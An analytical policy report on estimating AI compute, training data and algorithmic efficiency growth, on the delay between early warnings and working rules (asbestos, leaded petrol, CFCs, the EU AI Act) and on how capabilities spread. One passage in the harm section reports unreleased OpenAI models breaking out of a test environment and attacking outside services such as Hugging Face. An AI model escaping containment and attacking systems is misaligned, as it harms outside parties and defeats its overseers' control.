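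The growth rate of compute depends heavily on whether it is measured by the number of chips or by their total computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of chips shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

Most chip designers don't publish their sales, so researchers have to infer them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes different methods for different companies. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by price. AMD earned about 5 billion dollars from AI chips in 2024. If all of that had come from one model that sold for 10,000 to 15,000 dollars, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. For Amazon, the paper starts from two data centres that together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It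 assumes these are about half of the total, which it estimates at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, it compares outside estimates. Most analysts put 2024 production of one chip at 400,000 to 450,000, while the *Financial Times* reported 200,000.

The upper end of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for chip sales is usually about twice the lower end, so chip totals are much more reliable than estimates for single closed models. They are more reliable because companies report their revenue to investors but can keep training runs secret.

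By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

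Electric power is a useful check on estimates of compute growth, because data centres are hard to hide. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Computing power per watt must therefore have risen about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a matching figure for leading chips, with energy efficiency improving by about 40 per cent a year. The figures are not fully independent, because researchers sometimes work out computing power from electrical capacity.

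OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electrical capacity grew less than tenfold while computing power grew 17-fold, so an official who monitored only electricity would have missed almost half of the increase in computing power.

The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. All AI data centres together had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. Epoch AI's map of data centres covered 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute when it launched in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In September 2026 the map covered 86 sites with an estimated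 44 per cent, but more than half of the total is still known only from sales figures.

Frontier developers can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leading developers hold 20 per cent of all AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. A government that extended the fivefold trend into the 2030s would probably overestimate training compute.

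### Training data and the forecast of exhaustion

Developers measure training data in tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. That is a 120-fold increase, or about 2.6-fold a year. This rate is based on only two models, and most developers of closed models no longer publish token counts.

Growth at this rate led Pablo Villalobos and colleagues to predict in 2022 that developers would probably run out of high-quality human writing before 2026. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to train on a dataset of about that size between 2026 and 2032. The date moved later partly because researchers had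 found that carefully filtered web pages work well as training data and that models can usefully be trained on the same text several times.

Having ten times as much text would delay the date when developers run out by only about two and a half years. If training datasets grew 2.6-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens in 2025, they would reach 100 trillion in about one year, 300 trillion in just over two and 1,000 trillion in three and a half.

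Developers have since found training material that people did not write, such as synthetic data, which is text that a model produces for training another model. Alibaba, for example, used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen3's mathematics and programming data. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when researchers train each generation of models on the output of the last, the rarer parts of the original material disappear. Developers try to prevent this by keeping human text in the training data and discarding bad output.

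The other source is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the supply of practice does not depend on how much people have written. Reinforcement learning is the main way developers train reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The first came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

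The forecast runs to 2032, so nobody can call it wrong yet, but a shortage of human text would probably matter less now than it seemed to in 2022. It could still matter in fields where computers cannot check the answer. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists a data shortage among the possible limits on AI progress, along with a failure of gains on checkable problems to carry over to messier work.

A token count is a poor guide for a regulator because a trillion tokens of repetitive web pages count the same as a trillion tokens of difficult worked problems. Producing synthetic data also takes inference compute, which the formula for training compute leaves out.

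### Inferring better algorithms

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a curve to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The curve uses a model's size, training data and year to predict how well the model guesses the next word. They credited better methods with the improvement over time that size and data did not explain. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

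Other estimates are far higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the gap arises because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict the next word, so they would have missed improvements in how developers train a finished model to follow instructions or solve problems. Scores on problem-solving tests reflect those improvements, but they may also reflect developers training models for the tests.

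The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 work on catching up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to reach a capability that someone else already has. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a year later a second company matches it using 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a small model on the large model's answers. Efficiency appears to have risen 50-fold, but the second company could not have used so little compute without the first model.

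Some methods save more compute at larger scales, so a gain measured on small models may not hold for large ones. The measured gain can also depend heavily on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those price drops partly reflect cheaper chips and changing profit margins, so they don't measure algorithmic progress alone.

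Errors in the compute figures widen the range further. Suppose a newer model seems to match an older one with a third of the compute, and each compute figure is accurate to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the ratio of the two figures is accurate only to within a factor of about 4.7. The true efficiency gain could be 14-fold, or efficiency could have fallen slightly. Ho and colleagues avoided some of this error by using many models, but estimates for recent closed models have few good data points.

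For frontier training, a figure near 3 seems a more reasonable starting point, though the data behind it ends in 2023. The higher figures are more relevant to estimating how soon other developers will catch up.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with methods three times as efficient as in the base year, effective compute is 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is how much the developer would have needed with the base-year methods.

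The growth rates multiply as well. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, the figure is 300-fold.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Increase after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 144-fold | 1,728-fold |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 225-fold | 3,375-fold |
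| 5-fold | 60-fold | 300-fold | 90,000-fold | 27 million-fold |

Raising the estimate of annual compute growth from 4-fold to 5-fold roughly doubles the three-year result, while raising the estimate of annual efficiency growth from 3-fold to 60-fold multiplies it by 8,000. Algorithmic efficiency, the input that outsiders measure least accurately, therefore has by far the largest effect on the total, and a very precise count of chips would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

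The last row is best read as a stress test because it combines growth in compute at the frontier with efficiency gains that researchers measured among developers catching up, and possibly no single company experienced both. Performance usually improves by less each time compute multiplies, so the 15-fold figure doesn't mean that models become 15 times as capable each year.

### From inputs to capability

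Among similar models, the link between compute and performance is regular enough for researchers to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. The link is much weaker among models built in different ways. For example, a regulator who ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute would probably have ranked the less capable model higher.

Inference compute explains part of this. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, all of them active, uses about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it works through the problem first and writes 20,000 tokens in all, it uses 40 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training compute is the same in both cases. A service that produced a billion of these longer answers a day would use as much compute in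 less than two and a half days as the whole training run in the earlier example.

Chip totals can also understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. That capacity depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Taking these into account, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the usual measure of computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

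Capability is hard to measure too. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its 2026 Mythos models started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A high score on an index also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, in a study summarised in its *Our latest work*. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index.

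### From capability to harm

The evidence on harm is weaker still. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. If capability led quickly and directly to harm, people might soon have suffered more cyber attacks. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, came out.

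This is evidence against a large and immediate rise, but a poll can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose each survey asked 1,000 people and 10 per cent reported an incident in the first. The margin of error on the change would be about 2.6 percentage points, so a rise to 12 per cent could go unnoticed. Among all US adults, that rise would mean more than 5 million extra people. Household polls also miss attacks on companies. In July 2026, as IFP recounts, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. An attack like that could do serious damage without changing how households answer a poll.

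The same capability can also reduce harm. Project Glasswing, an effort to repair important software before attackers can use such models, claims to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Epoch AI. Whether attacks rise or fall depends partly on whether defenders fix the flaws first, and no capability index measures that.

Training compute has grown steadily since 2020, so it will correlate with almost anything else that has changed steadily since then, including any gradual fall in junior hiring. Such a correlation is weak evidence that AI caused the change. A better test would compare similar occupations or regions that adopted AI at different times. That requires data on who uses AI and for what, which chip sales and training estimates don't include.

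Officials can look for measures closer to the harm, such as how well people recognise AI-generated images. In another study summarised in Epoch AI's list, US adults identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time for models released since 2025. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The result shows that most people can no longer rely on their eyes to avoid fake pictures, though it does not measure how many have lost money to one.

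## Estimating the delay from first warning to working rule

A better measure of harm protects people only if a rule follows. Feedback delay is the time from the start of a harm to a working rule against it. It consists of onset, detection, attribution, lawmaking and enforcement. A government that estimates each stage separately can see where it could save time. For example, a larger survey speeds up detection but does not speed up a bill that is stuck in parliament.

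### The stages of feedback delay

Onset is the time a harm takes to build up until people can observe it. Asbestos fibres lodge in a worker's lungs the day he breathes them in, but the fatal effects can take 20 to 40 years to develop, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. For a new technology, the best estimate of onset usually comes from an older harm that works in a similar way. If AI tools weakened children's reading, the effect on exam results would probably take about as long to appear as the effect of a bad teaching method.

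A harm can't be detected reliably until it is larger than the error in the data. Suppose a harm affects another 0.5% of the population each year, and a survey can reliably detect changes of 2.6 percentage points or more. Detection then takes about five years. A survey 16 times as large has a quarter of the error and would detect the harm in about 16 months. Collecting and publishing the results adds to the delay. If nobody collects the data, the harm may never be detected.

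Attribution means showing what caused the harm. Officials can estimate how long this will take from how long similar scientific disputes lasted, and from whether researchers can still find unexposed people to compare with exposed ones. The time also depends on how much proof the government demands.

Lawmaking is the easiest stage to estimate, because comparable laws have known dates. The enforcement stage begins when a law takes effect and ends when officials can carry out inspections and impose penalties. It includes transition periods, hiring and lawsuits.

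If each of the five stages takes between one and three years, the total is between 5 and 15 years. If the stages varied independently, the total would be between about 8 and 12 years nine times in ten. But they may not be independent. An industry that obstructs research is likely to fight the law as well, so long delays tend to occur together. Stages can also overlap, which shortens the total.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

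The start of a slow harm is hard to date, so historians often count from the first credible warning. Each case study in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* was meant to identify when that warning came and what the authorities then did or failed to do.

For asbestos, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the harmful effects of the dust. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for part of the industry. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease "were badly missed". Use kept growing until the 1970s, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety. The EU passed a directive to protect workers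 in 1983. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *European Asbestos Conference* gives 1 January 2005 as the date the EU's ban took effect, 107 years after Deane's warning.

Even a complete ban does not immediately end a harm that takes years to appear. The European Commission's *On working towards an asbestos-free future* (2022) attributes more than 70,000 deaths in the EU in 2019 to asbestos exposure at work, most of it in the past.

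Leaded petrol shows how detection and attribution can fail even when experts know the danger. In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. A year later Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger over busy streets. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that about a dozen workers who made the additive later died, some after hallucinating.

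The Surgeon General's hearing on leaded petrol in May 1925 lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, thought that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. He took the lack of reported harm as proof of safety, though nobody had looked for slow damage.

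An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years, according to Needleman and Gee, General Motors and the additive's manufacturer ran and paid for all the studies.

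Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. Critics pointed out that both groups had probably breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, but their food and utensils also contained lead. The geochemist Clair Patterson finally showed in 1965 that lead levels which doctors considered normal were far above natural ones. AI could present the same difficulty, because once nearly every office uses it, economists will struggle to find offices without it for comparison.

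The harm from lead was also hard to see in any one person. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. The industry dismissed this as small. But if IQ scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a five-point fall in the average raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. Among 50 million children, that would put another 1.25 million below 70.

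The US Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on lead in petrol in December 1973, without waiting for this study. Manufacturers sued, and a court struck the limits down. An appeal court restored them in 1976, ruling that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The lawsuits had added more than two years to the delay. Meanwhile, General Motors had turned against lead because lead ruined the catalytic converters the company needed to meet other pollution limits.

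Governments with similar evidence can take very different lengths of time to make laws. Germany and Britain both decided in 1971 to reduce lead in petrol. Germany reached a limit of 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, while Britain did not decide on that limit until 1981. Needleman and Gee's chapter suggests that Britain may have been slower because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives. Britain also set a high standard of proof. In the 1980s the government asked a scientific panel whether the evidence proved obvious harm to British children. If the government had instead asked at what level harm began, the panel could have supported action sooner.

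The end of the delay depends on what counts as a working rule. Needleman and Gee date the complete American phase-out of leaded petrol to 1995, while *Ethyl lead gas history* puts it in 1986. The dates probably differ because regulators cut the permitted amount of lead to a very low level in 1986 but allowed small quantities for another decade. Blood tests are a better check than either date. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000.

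Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987, while researchers were still confirming that chlorine had caused the hole. The treaty took effect in 1989, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

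| Hazard | First credible warning | Lasting national or international limit | Years from warning to limit | Ban or near-complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931 (Britain) | 33 | 2005 (EU) |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1976 (United States, after lawsuits) | 54 | 1995 (United States) |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1989 (international treaty) | 15 | 1996 (rich countries) |

The ozone case was faster partly because chemists could explain the mechanism before the damage appeared, and partly because only a few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

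### Two rules that came before the harm

Scientists who worked with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, restricted their own research before it hurt anyone. Researchers warned about the risks at a conference in June 1973. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded in June 1976.

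The whole process took three years, and the voluntary pause began after one. The scientists acted on a possible mechanism, so there was no detection or attribution stage. Lawmaking was short because the main funder could attach conditions to its grants without a new law. Few laboratories were involved, and most of the people who had to stop work had a say in the rules.

The feared accidents did not happen, and the institutes began to relax the guidelines within three years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it. Years of research gave biologists good reason to think that they had overestimated the danger, although safe experiments under strict containment do not prove that the same experiments would have been safe without it. The mistake did fairly little harm because the funder could loosen its rules as quickly as it had made them.

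The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became less useful over time because it did not cover ordinary computers. Record companies had feared that digital tape recorders would let people make endless perfect copies of music. Congress required the recorders to contain a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked digital copies of those copies. It also imposed a royalty of 2 per cent on the recorders and 3 per cent on blank media.

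Six years later Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable player for compressed music files copied from a computer. The record industry sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court decided that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device under the Act. File sharing spread that year. Congress had foreseen mass copying, but it had tied the rule to the machine it expected people to use. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI if they defined dangerous systems by one way of building them.

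### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of such histories. The first, in 2001, contained 14 case studies. In it, the agency argues that governments tend to act late because prevention has a definite cost that falls on known people soon, while the harm from doing nothing is less tangible, comes later and falls on many. Because the editors chose hazards on which governments had acted too late, the collection can show how delay happens but not how common it is.

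The editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but found none suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched books, articles and websites for claims that governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk, and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They collected 88 claims, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation.

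They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. They checked each claim against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, and used individual studies where there were no reviews.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
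| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government regulated | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole American population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease. The other two were the 1977 decision to require a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and the long American reluctance to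 approve irradiated food.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Four out of 88, about 5 per cent, is the share of critics' complaints that passed a strict test, not the share of precautionary rules that were unnecessary. To estimate the share of unnecessary rules, researchers would need a list of all precautionary rules, or a random sample of them.

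Selection can bias the count in either direction. Critics may have included weak cases to make regulation look foolish, which would lower the proportion of real false alarms. They may also have overlooked hundreds of obscure rules that achieved nothing. Suppose 300 of a government's 1,000 precautionary rules were unnecessary. If only one unnecessary rule in 75 became well known enough to appear in a book, researchers would find only four of the 300 false alarms. A ban can also stop the research that would have shown a product to be safe, and products that companies abandon in anticipation of a ban don't become case studies.

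The count also depends on the definition, which excludes rules that were far too strict for a small but real risk. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to involve harmless products that governments had regulated, the count would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For example, they class monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

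The review shows that many well-known stories of overreaction are wrong. It also shows that a mistaken rule takes time to correct. Officials knew within a year that swine flu had not returned, but the saccharin warning lasted until 2000, 23 years after the decision to require it. The value of keeping options open therefore depends on how quickly a government can both make and withdraw a rule.

Five of the histories in the second collection show the benefits of a quick response, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. The site also reports the agency's view that people now adopt technologies faster and more widely than before, so risks can spread before society understands them.

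### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, on 21 April 2021. The proposal mainly covered particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated. The European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products in June 2023, and negotiators reached a political agreement that December.

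The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, only on 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Five and a quarter years is a fair estimate of the delay for a new law of this size. For general-purpose models, the 32 months from the 2023 agreement to enforcement are more relevant, because negotiators could still revise the text until that agreement. That period is closer to the age of the law's technical assumptions when enforcement started.

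The next change could take less time. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act as a whole will be hard to amend, but that the Commission can update some important provisions through secondary legislation. They also find it unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a system to its list of high-risk uses. If that stays unclear, a shorter legal procedure might save little time.

Governments can also bypass the legislature. President Biden imposed reporting requirements on AI developers by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order can save years of lawmaking, but it gives companies and regulators much less assurance that the rule will last.

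### A data leak and a hiring gap

Discrete incidents can have very short feedback delays. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline the same day and published an explanation on 24 March. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the incident and other problems, such as the lack of age checks.

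The order came only ten days after the leak. Engineers could trace the leak to a specific bug, and the authority already had the powers it needed under the EU's data protection law. That law had taken more than six years, from its proposal in 2012 until it applied in 2018. This delay was just as long as for other laws, but it was over before the leak.

The public may still learn of an incident late if only the developer can see it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its Claude model. Over about ten days, it investigated, closed accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detection. A legal deadline for reporting could shorten such delays, but only if the developer notices the incident.

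Diffuse harm takes much longer to establish, as the dispute over young workers and AI shows. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used monthly records for millions of workers, supplied by ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, then tracked employment by age group, starting before ChatGPT's release.

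In the paper's November 2025 version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed ones, compared with 13 per cent in the first version, published that August. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The calculation allows for changes that affect a whole company in a given month, so a firm that shrank because it lost customers would not by itself produce the gap.

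The main rival explanation is that companies cut junior hiring for other reasons. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Job advertisements for software developers began to fall in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Comparing jobs within a company does not fully rule this out. A software firm short of money might stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring receptionists, and the data would look much as if AI had replaced the programmers.

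Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) used a national household survey and found no clear disruption to the overall mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no average effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours.

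These results and the Stanford study's could both be correct. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2 per cent of all employment, a 16 per cent fall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.3 per cent, which a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Danish study also covered people who had jobs, while the harm may fall mostly on people who were never hired.

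The gap in the payroll data is large and precise enough to count as detection, but economists have not settled its cause. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University (2025) used data on job advertisements and careers to compare firms before and after they adopted AI. Junior employment fell at these firms relative to firms that did not adopt AI, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways.

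The Stanford economists published their first estimate 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If lawmaking then took 39 months and enforcement began 24 months after that, as with the AI Act, the total delay would be eight years, even if everyone accepted the cause at once. Each year of dispute about the cause would add another year unless legislators started drafting before the dispute ended.

### The arithmetic of a delayed rule

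AI models change while a government prepares a rule to regulate them. If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, the total increase is that factor raised to the power of the delay in years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown an estimated fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, after a three-year delay, the rule would apply to systems trained with 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) the compute of those its drafters saw.

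| Growth in training compute per year | 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold | 243-fold |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 64-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 125-fold | 3,125-fold |
| 6-fold | 6-fold | 216-fold | 7,776-fold |

If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of about 4,700 over the AI Act's 63 months, and by about 73 over the 32 months since the political agreement. The largest figures in the table are less reliable as forecasts, because developers' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips.

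A model's capability does not grow in proportion to its training compute. The usual measure of training error falls as a power of compute, as Kolt and colleagues note. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI estimated the exponent at about 0.05 for language models, which implies that 125 times the compute reduces the error by only about 21 per cent. A small fall in average error can still come with a sudden new ability, so the 21 per cent figure does not measure how much more dangerous the model is.

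Harm also does not rise in proportion to compute, since it depends partly on how people use a model. The figure of 125 therefore measures how far the technology has moved from what the drafters knew, which affects some rules more than others. A ban on using AI to impersonate a bank applies equally well to a larger model, but a duty that starts at a fixed amount of compute works less well as models grow. If the drafters set the threshold at the level of the largest existing model, three years later it would also cover models with less than a hundredth of the compute of the new largest one.

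If training compute grows fivefold a year, halving the delay from three years to 18 months reduces the growth during the delay from 125-fold to about 11-fold. To get the same result with a three-year delay, annual growth would have to fall to about 2.2-fold.

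## Estimating how fast control spreads to more actors

While a government prepares a rule, the technology it wants to regulate reaches more people. Officials can negotiate with three companies, but if 3,000 organisations have the same capability by the time the rule takes effect, some of them in countries without such a rule, it will restrain a much smaller share of them.

Diffusion of control is the spread of a capability, or of dependence on it, until no small group of actors can restrain it. Access spreads when more actors become able to build or run a capability, so that stopping one of them achieves little. Dependence spreads when institutions come to rely on a capability so heavily that none can stop using it. A government needs to estimate access and dependence separately because either can spread without the other. Thousands of people might be able to run a system for forging documents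 that no institution needs, while every hospital in a country might depend on a system that only one company can build.

### Cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how access spreads. A developer's investment i buys an amount of compute f<sub>h</sub>(i), which algorithms turn into performance f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)). Both conversions improve over time, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar and better methods achieve more with each operation.

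The improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). It also means that a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). If the cost of a given level of performance falls 100-fold, a capability that used to cost $100 million costs $1 million, which a small company can afford. But a large company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. The largest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and others follow as it gets cheaper.

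If a dangerous capability requires a very capable model, it will probably appear first at a few large companies, which officials can find and question. This gives a government some time. Pilz and colleagues think the period between the capability's discovery at these companies and its spread to careless or malicious actors is critical, because society can use it to prepare.

The leaders' advantage protects people from some dangers but not others. A company with the best model can search for software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. But in biology, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. The advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has little room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company gains almost nothing by spending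 more on them, and everyone else has caught up.

### The time until a model becomes affordable

The length of this period depends on how quickly costs fall. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power that a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or growth of about 1.4-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.4 × g each year. A 100-fold fall then takes ln(100) ÷ ln(1.4 × g) years.

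The table starts with a training run that costs $100 million today. The efficiency figures cover the range of published estimates. The highest estimates measure how cheaply later developers catch up.

| Efficiency growth per year | Fall in cost per year | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 6-fold | 8.4-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
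| 60-fold | 84-fold | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Better algorithms affect this estimate more than cheaper chips do. If the price of computing stopped falling, the cost would take 4.2 years to fall to $1 million instead of 3.2 at the lowest rate of growth in algorithmic efficiency. At the highest rate, it would take about a month longer than if computing prices kept falling.

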